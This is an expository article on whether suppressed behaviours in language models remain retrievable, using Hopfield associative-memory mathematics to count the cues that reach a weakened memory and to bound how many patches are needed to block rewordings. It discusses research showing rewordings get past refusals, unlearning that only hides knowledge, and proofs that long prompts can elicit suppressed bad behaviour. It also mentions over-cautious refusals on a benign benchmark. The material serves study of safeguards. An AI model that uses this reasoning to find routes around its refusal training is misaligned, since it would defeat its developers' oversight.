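# How Many Inputs Retrieve a Suppressed Behavior from an Associative Memory

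## Associative memory, suppression and three ways to count routes

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, sometimes refuses a request in one wording and fulfils it in another. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found a harmless example in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*. They asked gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other local services in the 100 largest metropolitan areas of the United States, with nine wordings of each question. The model never refused the wording that began "List a few well-regarded options", but it refused 64 to 84% of the time when asked which doctor or nursing home to pick for a family member, or which to trust most.

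Almost all the doctors it did name were invented. Only 4% of the names matched a clinician in the right city, and those matched by coincidence because the names were common. So the friendlier wording brought out the behavior of naming doctors on request, but no stored knowledge of doctors.

Nine wordings are a tiny sample of the ways to ask for a doctor. How many of the others would work? This matters more when a developer has trained a model to withhold dangerous instructions or private data. In the theory of associative memory, anything that resembles a stored item closely enough will retrieve it. If language models work the same way, very many wordings may succeed and blocking them one at a time may be hopeless, depending on what the model stores, how its developer suppressed it, and what "how many" means.

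### Recall by content

A person trying to recall a half-forgotten word can start from similar words. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) gives the example of someone trying to remember the word for the sloping floor of a cinema, who tries "ramp", then "radial", and arrives at "rake". Ordinary computer memory retrieves items by address instead, so a program that gets one digit of the address wrong fetches something unrelated.

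The physicist John Hopfield introduced the standard model of associative memory. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) imagined a memory holding the full reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should return the whole entry from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would return it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier". In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) define associative memory by these two abilities, finding information by its content and correcting errors in the input.

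The cue is the input from which recall starts. In Hopfield's network, the cue sets the starting state of a collection of on/off units, and each unit then readjusts to the signals from the others until nothing changes. An attractor is a state to which these dynamics return from nearby states. When the memory works properly, the stored items are attractors. An item's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end at that item. Hopfield compared this to a ball rolling through a landscape of hills and valleys, in which the valley floor is the attractor and the slopes leading down to it are the basin.

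For a language model, the cue is the prompt or the internal state that the prompt produces. A route is any input that leads to the stored content or behavior. Routes and basins need separate terms because a prompt can be a route even when no basin is involved, as the next cases show.

### Suppression and erasure

Suppression makes content or behavior appear less often but leaves it stored. Erasure removes it from storage, so no input can retrieve it and there are no routes to count.

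Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete one item in a trained model's parameters as they would delete a row in a database. A developer can retrain the model from scratch without the offending data, but this is expensive and doesn't guarantee what the model will output. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce one by generalizing from other data.

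Most practical methods therefore suppress. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attempts to make language models lose specific content, notes that suppression can act on the input, the internal state or the scores from which the model picks its words. In commercial products, some suppression happens outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals that the model writes from those that come from a separate filter on the input or output. On one benchmark of over-cautious refusals, the input filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself declined only another 6.2%. A rewording that gets past such a filter still counts as a route, but the gap it exposes is in a separate program, so it is not evidence about the model's memory.

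There is also an intermediate case between suppressed output and true forgetting, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes as a weakened internal trace. The absence of knowledge from a model's answers is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that one part of a model governs what appears in its answers and another governs what its hidden states encode, so a method can suppress knowledge in the answers without removing it from the hidden states.

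*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) classifies content as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed, and as erased if none does. A separate readout of the model's internal states agreed with this division. In a model trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present, the readout identified the concealed correct answer 85% of the time, compared with 30% for questions the model could not answer in the first place. After unlearning, the readout's accuracy fell to the level of those unknown questions.

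Under this criterion, one input that retrieves the behavior is enough to establish suppression, whereas a finding of erasure rests on the failure of every input tried so far. The criterion is also weaker than strict erasure. Dingeto accepts that a little further training can bring back some of the "erased" content, so something must have remained in the weights that no known input could reach.

### Number, share and distance

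"How many inputs work?" can mean three things. The number is the count of all inputs that retrieve the item. The share is the fraction that retrieve it among the inputs people actually send. The distance is how far an ordinary failing input is from the nearest one that succeeds.

A toy model shows how widely the three counts can differ. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and accepts only ten-word prompts, which allows 10⁴⁰ prompts. Suppose also that it gives a certain answer only if the prompt opens with one particular word. The other nine words can be anything, so 10³⁶ prompts retrieve the answer, but they are only one in 10,000 of the possible prompts. Their share of the prompts people actually send depends on how often people open with that word.

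| What unlocks the answer | Number of routes | Share of users' prompts | Distance from a prompt that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening word "List" | 10³⁶ | perhaps 1 in 50 | one word |
| The opening word "Marzipan" | 10³⁶ | close to zero | one word |
| Four rare words in the first four places | 10²⁴ | practically zero | up to four words |

Nobody could block 10³⁶ prompts by listing them, but a single rule about the opening word would block them all. Ordinary users would find the answer by accident every day if that word were "List", but almost never if it were "Marzipan". Even then, an attacker who knew where to look would need to change only one word.

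In Hopfield's simulations, the distance from which a pattern was reliably recalled was a poor guide to the share of states that led to it. He stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units, which has about 1.07 billion possible states. Cues that differed from the nearest stored pattern in at most five units reached it more than 90% of the time. Around any one pattern there are 174,437 such states, or roughly one state in 6,000. A symmetry in the update rule makes the mirror image of each pattern stable too, and the ten neighborhoods together cover less than 0.2% of all states. But when Hopfield started the network from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in one of the ten patterns, so most of the successful starts lay well outside the region of dependable recall. An estimate of the share based on that region would have been several hundred times too low. How often random starts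 ended in each of the ten patterns also varied by a factor of twenty.

Even in this small network, the size of a stored item's basin varies with the update rule and with how the experimenter draws the cues, as Dehghani (2026) stresses in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. The share of prompts that produce a given behavior in a language model also depends on how the prompts are drawn. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They generated prompts from several artificial distributions with explicit probabilities, and the estimates for a given model differed substantially between distributions. They also explain that red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave, cannot provide such a share because it steers toward prompts that work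 without measuring how common they are.

Estimating the share in actual use requires imitating actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for OpenAI's models, deployment-like conversations gave better estimates than deliberately challenging prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Eshra and colleagues note that this kind of direct simulation becomes too imprecise once the behavior is rare enough.

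The difficulty with distance is choosing how to measure it. For on/off units, one can count the units that differ. For prompts, one might count changed words or measure how far the model's internal state moves, and these measures can conflict. For example, translating a request into Zulu changes every word but hardly any of its meaning.

All three measures also assume that an input either always works or always fails. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) accounts for this with an "elicitation probability", the chance that a single sampled answer to a given query shows the behavior. For many queries this probability was above zero but small, often below 1%, so a count of routes needs a threshold. The family-member wording in Ibrahim and Zaki's audit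 counts as a route to a doctor's name at a threshold of one in ten but not at one half. Low thresholds matter when people can retry, because a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

The best measure depends on the risk being assessed. For accidental harm to ordinary users, it is the share of inputs that retrieve the behavior. For someone deliberately searching for such an input, distance is more useful, together with the resources each attempt requires. The total number of these inputs matters mainly to a developer who hopes to block them with a list.

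### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that passes through a fixed sequence of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes the running vector as input and adds to it. An activation is the vector the model computes for a token at a given layer.

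Each layer adds to the residual stream in two ways. Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the token's residual stream. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

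Attention resembles an associative memory in some ways. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a matrix **M** stores pairs of keys and values as a sum of products, **M** = Σ **k**ᵢᵀ**v**ᵢ, and the output for a query **q** is **qM**. A query close to a stored key returns approximately the value paired with that key. In a transformer's attention, however, the keys and values come from the input text. The model stores what it learned in training in its weights, including the large feed-forward matrices.

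After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Developers train the model's weights in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. Developers show the model examples of declining certain requests, or reward it for declining them, which adjusts the weights until refusals become likely. This training isn't designed to remove what the model stored during pretraining.

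The transformer's architecture gives serious reason to doubt that basins explain what the model does. A Hopfield-type associative memory keeps updating until it settles, whereas a transformer with ten layers, as Krotov and colleagues observe, must produce its output after exactly ten steps, whether or not it has settled. Each layer also has its own weights, so the transformer does not repeat a single update rule. The architecture does not guarantee that two slightly different activations will move closer together.

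Pham (2026) argues in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that a system is an associative memory if it has basins, however they arise, and that training a model to predict parts of its data from the rest can create them. The evidence comes from language diffusion models, which restore corrupted text over many steps. As the training set grew, basins around training examples shrank and basins around unseen text expanded. Most chatbots instead write one token at a time, so the finding makes basins in them plausible but does not show that they exist.

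Reliable recall can also occur without a broad basin. In *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing* (2026), the cue keeps driving a recurrent network for a while, whereas Hopfield's cue only sets the starting point. The cue reliably leads the network to the right memory, even though outcomes from many of the surrounding states are so finely mixed that the destination is unpredictable. A prompt is similar in one respect, because the transformer draws on it again for every token it writes. Many successful rewordings may therefore reflect the prompt's continuing influence rather than a basin. To establish a basin, a researcher has to disturb the activations directly and check whether the later computation undoes the disturbance.

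## A Hopfield network with one weakened memory

A Hopfield network certainly has basins of attraction, and physicists have calculated much of their behavior. An experimenter can also suppress one memory by weakening its stored pattern by an exact amount, without changing the others, and then check which cues still retrieve it.

### Storage and recall

The network has N units, and unit i has a state xᵢ of +1 or −1. A memory is a pattern that assigns one of these values to every unit. Write ξᵢᵏ for the value that pattern k assigns to unit i. In the notation of Dehghani, Hopfield's storage rule gives each pair of units a connection strength, or coupling, of

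Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ ξᵢᵏ ξⱼᵏ

and leaves each unit unconnected to itself. Researchers call the rule Hebbian, after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity changes the connections between neurons. A pattern in which two units agree adds 1/N to their coupling, and a pattern in which they disagree subtracts 1/N. Each coupling is therefore a sum over all the patterns, and no single coupling holds a readable copy of any memory.

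During recall, each unit adds up the signals from the others to get its local field, hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ. The units update one at a time in random order, and each takes the sign of its field.

Suppose four units store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the cue is (+1, −1, −1, −1), with the second unit wrong. The second unit's coupling to the first is +1/4, and its couplings to the third and fourth are −1/4. Its field is (1/4)(+1) + (−1/4)(−1) + (−1/4)(−1) = 3/4. The field is positive, so the unit switches to +1. The other three units already have the same signs as their fields, so they don't change, and the network has recovered the pattern.

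The process always stops. Hopfield proved this with a quantity that behaves like energy:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ.

If unit i flips, the energy E changes by 2xᵢhᵢ, where xᵢ is the state before the flip. A unit flips only when its state and its field have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. Since the number of states is finite, the network must eventually reach a state in which no unit flips. The proof requires symmetric couplings (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ) and updating one unit at a time. If all the units update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever.

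The stored patterns tend to be the stopping points because their energy is low. Let mᵏ be the overlap between the current state and pattern k. Apart from a constant, the energy equals −(N/2) Σₖ (mᵏ)², so a state that closely matches one pattern lies in a valley about N/2 deep.

Other states can have low energy too. One example is a blend of three unrelated patterns, in which each unit takes the value that at least two of them assign to it. The blend has an overlap of ½ with each pattern and an energy of about −3N/8. This valley is shallower than a true memory's, but the network can still get stuck in it. Such unintended attractors are called spurious states, and some resemble no stored pattern. In Hopfield's 30-unit network, about 10% of random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

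### Crosstalk and the capacity limit

Suppose the current state has overlap m with pattern 1 and resembles none of the others. The local field then splits into two parts:

hᵢ ≈ m ξᵢ¹ + crosstalk.

The first part, the signal, pushes every unit toward its value in pattern 1. The crosstalk comes from the other p − 1 patterns. Each contributes a term of random sign and typical size 1/√N, so their sum has a standard deviation of about √(p/N), or √a, where a = p/N is the load.

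Dehghani simulated a network of 400 units and 18 random patterns, a load of 0.045. The cue was one of the patterns with 112 of its 400 bits (28%) flipped, so its overlap with the original was 1 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.44. The signal was therefore 0.44 against crosstalk of about 0.21, so the field has the wrong sign for only about 2% of units. A first round of updates should correct most of the 112 errors, and the signal grows as the errors disappear. In the simulation, the network recovered the pattern perfectly.

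As the load rises, so does the crosstalk. Hopfield's simulations suggested that recall breaks down at about 0.15N patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated the limit for very large networks with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. The simple estimate of crosstalk is too low because it leaves out feedback. Each wrong unit disturbs the fields of the others, which tips a few more units over and amplifies the crosstalk. With a factor r for this amplification, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(ar), and the recalled state satisfies three equations:

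m = erf( m / √(2ar) )

C = √(2/(πar)) · exp( −m²/(2ar) )

r = 1/(1 − C)²

The error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1. Here it gives the overlap produced by a signal in bell-curve noise. C measures how easily the units flip, and it is large when many of them have fields close to zero.

Above a load of about 0.138, the equations have no solution with a positive overlap, and recall fails abruptly. Just below this limit, the recalled state still has an overlap of 0.967 with the memory, so fewer than 2% of its units are wrong. Feedback makes the crosstalk at that load about 22% larger than the simple estimate. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) surveys later refinements of the method, which change the limit only from 0.1379 to 0.1382.

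The limit is lower if every unit must be recalled correctly. For that case, Stojnic gives a capacity of about N/(2 ln N), which is about 33 patterns for 400 units, compared with 55 under the 0.138 limit. Both formulas describe very large networks, so they are only a guide at this size, but Dehghani's 18 patterns are well below both limits.

The network can retrieve a memory even if other states have lower energy. Amit and colleagues found that the memories are the lowest-energy states only at loads below about 0.051. Between 0.051 and 0.138, states that resemble no memory have lower energy, but a cue close enough to a memory still leads to that memory because the network only moves to lower energy from its starting point.

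### How many cues lead to one memory

In Dehghani's run, one cue with 112 flipped bits worked. If every state within 112 flips of the pattern also worked, there would be about 2³³⁸ such states (the sum of the binomial coefficients C(400, k) for k from 0 to 112). That is too many to list, but it is only about 1 in 2⁶² of the network's 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, or one in 3.5 billion billion. A random state typically differs from the pattern in about 200 units, give or take 10, so it almost never comes within 112.

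The assumption that every cue this close works is almost certainly false if taken literally. Two random patterns differ in about 200 of the 400 units. Flipping 112 of those 200 units in pattern 1 to match pattern 2 produces a cue that is 112 flips from pattern 1 but only about 88 from pattern 2, so the network will probably settle into pattern 2. Random flips would almost never produce such a cue, but someone choosing the flips deliberately could do so easily.

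Even if such exceptions left only one in a thousand of the states working, about 2³²⁸ would remain. The estimate is more sensitive to the radius, because about 62% of the states in the region lie at its edge, with exactly 112 flips. If recall became unreliable beyond 100 flips instead of 112, the estimate would fall by a factor of about 200,000.

The basin's share of all states is even less certain, because the true basin may extend far beyond the region of dependable recall, as in Hopfield's smaller network. In Dehghani's network, the 18 patterns and their 18 mirror images have separate basins, so a basin can contain at most 1/36 of all states on average. The share could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 2⁶², if the assumption roughly holds, to about 1 in 36, and one successful run can't narrow that range.

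Besides the update rule and the choice of cues, the answer would depend on random noise in the updates and similarity between the patterns, both of which Dehghani lists as influences on basin size. It would also depend on the number of stored patterns, because each added pattern contributes crosstalk.

### Weakening one memory

We weaken pattern 1 by multiplying its contribution to every coupling by a strength s between 0 and 1, leaving the other patterns at full strength. Setting s = 1 changes nothing, while setting s = 0 removes every trace of pattern 1 from the couplings, which is true erasure. Anyone who knows the pattern can do this exactly, because each coupling is the sum of the patterns' contributions.

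In between, the signal shrinks from m to sm while the other patterns produce crosstalk as before. The first two of the three equations become

m = erf( sm / √(2ar) )

C = √(2/(πar)) · exp( −s²m²/(2ar) )

and the third stays the same. To solve them, let y = sm/√(2ar), the signal divided by √2 times the crosstalk. The first equation is then m = erf(y), and the definition of y gives √(ar) = s·erf(y)/(y√2). The second and third equations together give √(ar) = √a + √(2/π)·exp(−y²). Setting these two expressions for √(ar) equal and solving for s gives

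s = y · [ √(2a) + (2/√π)·exp(−y²) ] / erf(y).

For a given load, the critical strength is the lowest value the right-hand side takes as y varies. If s is smaller than that value, no y satisfies the equation, and the network has no stable state close to pattern 1. *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model* (Karandashev, Kryzhanovsky and Litinskii, 2012) derives an algebraically equivalent equation for a network in which one pattern has its own weight.

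Minimizing the formula numerically gives the first two rows of the table below. The third uses Karandashev and colleagues' value, and the last recovers the ordinary capacity limit.

| Load | Patterns in 400 units | Critical strength | Units correct just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.33 | 99.8% |
| 0.045 | 18 | 0.63 | 99.4% |
| 0.12 | 48 | 0.94 | 98.5% |
| 0.138 | 55 | 1 | 98.4% |

In a network with Dehghani's load, a memory can lose over a third of its strength and remain retrievable. In a nearly empty network, it can lose two thirds. Near capacity, losing a few percent makes it irretrievable.

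The last column shows that successful recall stays accurate until the memory is almost lost. At a load of 0.045 and a strength of 0.7, a successful cue retrieves the memory with fewer than one unit in a thousand wrong. At a strength of 0.63, it still retrieves more than 99% of the pattern. Slightly below that strength, the stable state near the memory disappears. Someone who looked only at successful recalls therefore could not tell whether suppression had barely affected the memory or almost eliminated it.

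Karandashev and colleagues tested the theory in networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 units. At a load of 0.12, they varied the weight of one pattern around the predicted threshold of 0.944, started the network at that pattern and measured the final overlap. The overlap jumped near the predicted threshold. Below the threshold it did not drop to zero, but the results moved closer to the predicted step as the networks grew. The thresholds in the table would be even less sharp in a network of only 400 units.

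In the theory, weakening one memory also leaves the capacity limit for the others unchanged. Strengthening one doesn't affect the others until its weight passes about 5.57, a threshold that already appears in *Local Minima of a Quadratic Binary Functional with Quasi-Hebbian Connection Matrix* (2010). A memory with twice the usual weight remains retrievable up to a load of about 0.8, far above the load at which all the ordinary memories are lost. If every pattern has a different weight, for example because some appeared more often during learning, the network recalls only those above a critical weight.

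Weakening a memory also reduces the number of cues that reach it. At the first update, a cue with overlap m produces a signal of sm, the same as a cue with overlap sm would produce with a full-strength memory. At s = 0.7, a cue needs an overlap of 0.44/0.7 ≈ 0.63 to produce the same first signal as Dehghani's cue did. That allows about 74 flipped bits instead of 112. About 2²⁷² states lie within 74 flips, which is only one in 2⁶⁶ of the cues in the original region but still far too many to list. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the later updates are weaker too.

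### Stored but out of reach

Weakening one memory to half strength in the network with 18 patterns puts it below the critical strength of 0.63, so the network drifts away from the memory even when the cue is the memory itself. By Dingeto's criterion this memory counts as erased, because no input retrieves it, even though half of its original contribution remains in every coupling.

The weakened memory can become retrievable again without anyone storing it again. The formula gives a critical strength of 0.5 at a load of about 0.027, or between ten and eleven patterns in 400 units. In theory, deleting eight of the other memories would therefore reduce the crosstalk enough to make the half-strength memory retrievable. A change to the weights can thus restore a suppressed memory when no cue can, even if the change is unrelated to that memory.

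Hopfield found another sign that unreachable memories can leave traces. He stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, far above its capacity. None of the patterns was stable, so the network could not recall them. But its units initially changed more slowly when he started it at a stored pattern than when he started it at an unfamiliar state. An observer who measured this difference could usually tell the two apart.

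Redundant storage makes suppression harder in a different way. Stojnic analyzed networks that store several noisy copies of each underlying pattern but never the pattern itself. At low enough loads, the network still recovers something close to the underlying pattern, and the average signal toward it grows in proportion to the number of copies. Removing one of ten copies would reduce that signal by only a tenth, so completely erasing one stored item can weaken the shared pattern just slightly.

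### Dense associative memories

Ordinary Hopfield networks store few patterns because their energy sums squared overlaps, which lets many weak overlaps compete with one strong one. A dense associative memory replaces the square with a higher power n, so each overlap contributes to the local field in proportion to its (n − 1)th power.

In a network of 400 units, an unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 0.05 with the current state. A cue with an overlap of 0.44 exceeds this by a factor of about 9. With n = 3, the network compares the squares of the overlaps, so the factor becomes about 77. If a small fraction of errors is acceptable, the number of patterns it can store grows with the number of units, N, as Nⁿ⁻¹ instead of N. But Dehghani points out that if the network keeps every pattern explicitly, the number of parameters grows with the number of patterns. Replacing the power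 with an exponential raises the capacity further, and in a special case the resulting update is the same calculation as transformer attention.

Larger capacity does not have to mean narrow basins. Mimura, Sumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory*, calculated how recall proceeds in very large networks whose units all update at once. Their simplified version, which ignores the influence of a unit's own past states, gives the overlap after each step as

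m(next) = erf( mⁿ⁻¹ / √(2a′) ),

where a′ is a load rescaled to allow for the extra crosstalk at higher n. Recall fails above a′ = 0.252 for n = 3 and above 0.197 for n = 4. For any smaller load, the equation has a lowest starting overlap from which the network still recovers the memory.

At a′ = 0.1 and n = 3, solving the equation gives a lowest starting overlap of about 0.42, so up to 29% of the bits can be wrong. Dehghani's run had almost the same error, but at this load a 400-unit network stores more than 5,000 patterns instead of 18. At the same a′, the tolerated error falls as n rises, to about 16% for n = 4 and below 3% for n = 10. Mimura and colleagues describe the basins as large even at high n, in the sense that the tolerated fraction of wrong units does not shrink as the network grows.

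These calculations apply to random patterns in the limit of infinite network size. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives guarantees for finite networks if no other pattern too closely resembles the states around the memory. Once the network is in one of those states, the expected number of wrong units falls by at least a fixed fraction in each round of updates.

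The same sharpening makes weakening a pattern a less effective way to suppress it. If one pattern in the n = 3 network has strength s, its signal becomes sm², and the simplified equation gives a critical strength of √(a′/0.252). With 18 patterns in 400 units, this is less than 0.04. The dense network could therefore still recall the pattern at 4% of its full strength, whereas the ordinary network loses it at 63%.

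### Hopfield's "unlearning"

The word "unlearning" has an older meaning in this field, almost the opposite of its meaning for language models. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, modeled a process that Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison had proposed as a function of dream sleep. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) describe the procedure in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*. The network starts from a random state and settles. The experimenter then applies the storage rule in reverse to slightly weaken the resulting state, and repeats the process many times. The purpose is to weaken spurious states so that the network recalls the true memories better.

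Takeuchi and colleagues studied a variant that subtracts the average correlations between units when their updates are very noisy, without the settling step. Their calculations and simulations both suggest that the variant suppresses spurious states and improves recall of the stored patterns.

Random starts also reach true memories, so the original procedure weakens those as well. Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, note that too many rounds destroy the memories the procedure was meant to help. In their alternative, every round strengthens one randomly chosen true memory and weakens the state the network has reached. In networks of 1,000 units storing random patterns, this kept a basin around the memories at every load (memories stored per unit) below 1, compared with the usual limit of 0.138.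 An older method, the pseudo-inverse rule, can also store patterns up to a load of 1, but its basins shrink to nothing as the load approaches that limit, so each memory can then be retrieved only from an almost perfect cue.

In a Hopfield network, machine unlearning corresponds to lowering the strength of one memory below the critical value needed to retrieve it. Hopfield's unlearning procedure instead weakens states that nobody stored, which makes the true memories easier to retrieve. It might undo an earlier suppression, because reducing interference lowers the strength a memory needs to be retrievable.

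## Does a large basin mean that blocking cues one by one must fail?

In the network of 400 units, perhaps 2³³⁸ different cues retrieve a single memory, so blocking them one at a time looks hopeless. The argument behind that impression has five premises:

1. Suppression leaves the item stored, and every cue in its basin still retrieves it.
2. The basin contains far more cues than anyone could list.
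3. Each patch blocks only the cue that prompted it, or a small neighborhood around that cue.
4. Developers can make only a limited number of patches.
5. Someone who wants the item can find a cue that no patch covers.

The limit on the number of patches is the safest of these claims. Making a billion patches every second for a century would produce only about 2⁶¹. The claim that a stored item always keeps a basin is weaker, since the half-strength memory in the 400-unit network had none. Under milder suppression the basin is still enormous, and the argument then depends on how much each patch blocks and which cues an attacker can reach.

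### Three kinds of patch

An exact block rejects only one particular cue. A filter that compares each prompt with a list of banned prompts works this way, so adding a comma to a banned prompt is enough to get past it.

A generalizing patch starts from one cue but also blocks similar cues. Developers usually make such patches by training the model on the prompt that retrieved the suppressed behavior, paired with a refusal. The resulting change in the weights also affects the model's answers to other prompts. Researchers can't predict from theory how far the effect spreads, so they have to measure it, as they have in trials of real patches.

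An item-level patch changes the stored item, for example by lowering the strength of one pattern in a Hopfield network. This makes retrieval harder from every cue, including cues that nobody has tried. The developer needs the original cue only to learn which item to weaken, however many other cues retrieve it.

### The covering bound

For patches that block cues, a simple count gives the minimum number needed. If one patch blocks at most V cues, then k patches block at most kV. Therefore

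patches needed ≥ (cues in the basin) / (cues that one patch blocks).

The true number is usually higher, because patches overlap and some of what they block lies outside the basin.

As in the earlier estimate, we assume the basin consists of every state within 112 flips (28%) of the memory. The table gives the bound for patches of different widths. A patch's width, or radius, is the largest number of units by which a cue can differ from the patch's center and still be blocked.

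| Patch radius | Cues that one patch blocks | Minimum number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact block) | 1 | 2³³⁸ |
| 40 units (10%) | 2¹⁸⁴ | 2¹⁵⁴ |
| 80 units (20%) | 2²⁸⁵ | 2⁵³ |
| 100 units (25%) | 2³²¹ | over 200,000 |
| 112 units (28%), centered on the memory | 2³³⁸ | 1 |

If each patch has a radius of 40, it blocks an enormous number of cues, but a developer would still need at least 2¹⁵⁴ patches to cover the basin. A single patch centered on the memory and as wide as the basin would cover all of it. The bound therefore rules out only narrow patches.

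A patch's center matters as well as its width. Nearly all the cues in the basin lie close to its edge, so two working cues drawn at random typically differ in about 161 units. A patch around one will almost never block the other unless the patch is far wider than 40 units.

A developer who collects several working cues can do better by taking a majority vote on each unit. If each cue is the memory with a random 28% of its units flipped, the errors mostly cancel out. A vote among 25 such cues gets all but about four of the 400 units right, which locates the center of the basin almost exactly. Training on many varied examples could work similarly. But an attacker can choose cues that have the same units flipped, and the vote then repeats those errors.

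A wide patch can also block cues that should work. This hardly matters in the 400-unit network, because the assumed basin is a tiny fraction of all states. In a language model, a patch wide enough to cover every wording of a dangerous request may also cover many harmless requests.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound gives every cue equal weight, but ordinary users use some cues more often than others. Suppose a thousand wordings account for 95% of users' accidental retrievals of an item. Blocking exactly those wordings would prevent 95% of the accidents, even though nearly all of the basin would remain open. Blocking cues one by one can therefore work well against accidents even when it is useless against an attacker.

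Narrow patches do almost nothing to stop an attacker who can draw cues freely from the basin. A million patches with a radius of 40 would block at most one in 2¹³⁴ of the cues. But in a Hopfield network, drawing a cue from the assumed basin requires already knowing at least 72% of the memory. Someone who knows none of it has to start from random states, and their chance of success is unknown and possibly tiny. Language models offer less of this protection, because a question can retrieve an answer that the person asking doesn't know.

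The bound also assumes that a patch acts on the cue before the network processes it. In Dehghani's network, one round of updates should leave a typical cue with fewer than ten wrong units out of 400, down from 112. A patch of radius 40 centered on the memory and applied after that round would catch almost all of the random cues. That one patch could replace at least 2¹⁵⁴ patches of the same radius at the input.

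Something similar could happen in a language model. A model that responds the same way to a request in English, in Zulu and in verse may represent all three versions similarly at some layer. If its decision to answer depended on a few features of that representation, a huge number of prompts would produce the same few internal cues, and a patch at that layer could cover them all.

There is weak evidence for this kind of grouping. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that the internal representations of LLaMA models form clusters according to whether the input expresses the positive or negative side of a behavior such as agreeableness. But two clusters of statements don't show that every route to a suppressed behavior passes through one small region, and a patch there will miss any route that bypasses it.

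### Can any partial suppression be safe?

Wolf and colleagues also give a reason to expect patches to fail that doesn't depend on basins. They treat a language model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The prompt then acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

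[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Text that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises these odds. Suppose each sentence drawn from P₋ adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. Then a long enough prompt can overcome any starting weight above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average behavior to within ε of the level guaranteed for the bad component, on a scale from −1 to +1.

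For example, let log 1/α be 20, so the bad component's weight is about two in a billion, and let β be 5 and ε be 0.1. The formula gives five sentences. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges the researchers estimated for LLaMA models.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model already trained to behave well. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used text it generated as the prompt. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also proved, under an additional assumption, that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ elicit the bad behavior. Their theoretical model therefore has many successful prompts, even if ordinary users almost never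 write them.

The theorem assumes that the bad component remains bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. These assumptions are often left out when the result is shortened to "any behavior with a nonzero probability can be elicited". If a model produces a bad sentence one time in a billion regardless of what came before, no prompt can make that behavior more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that keeps producing bad sentences once it has started.

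No cue can bring out the half-strength Hopfield memory either, because even a perfect match produces only a limited signal. In Wolf and colleagues' model, each additional sentence supplies more evidence, so only the prompt's length limits the signal. They suggest that capping prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard.

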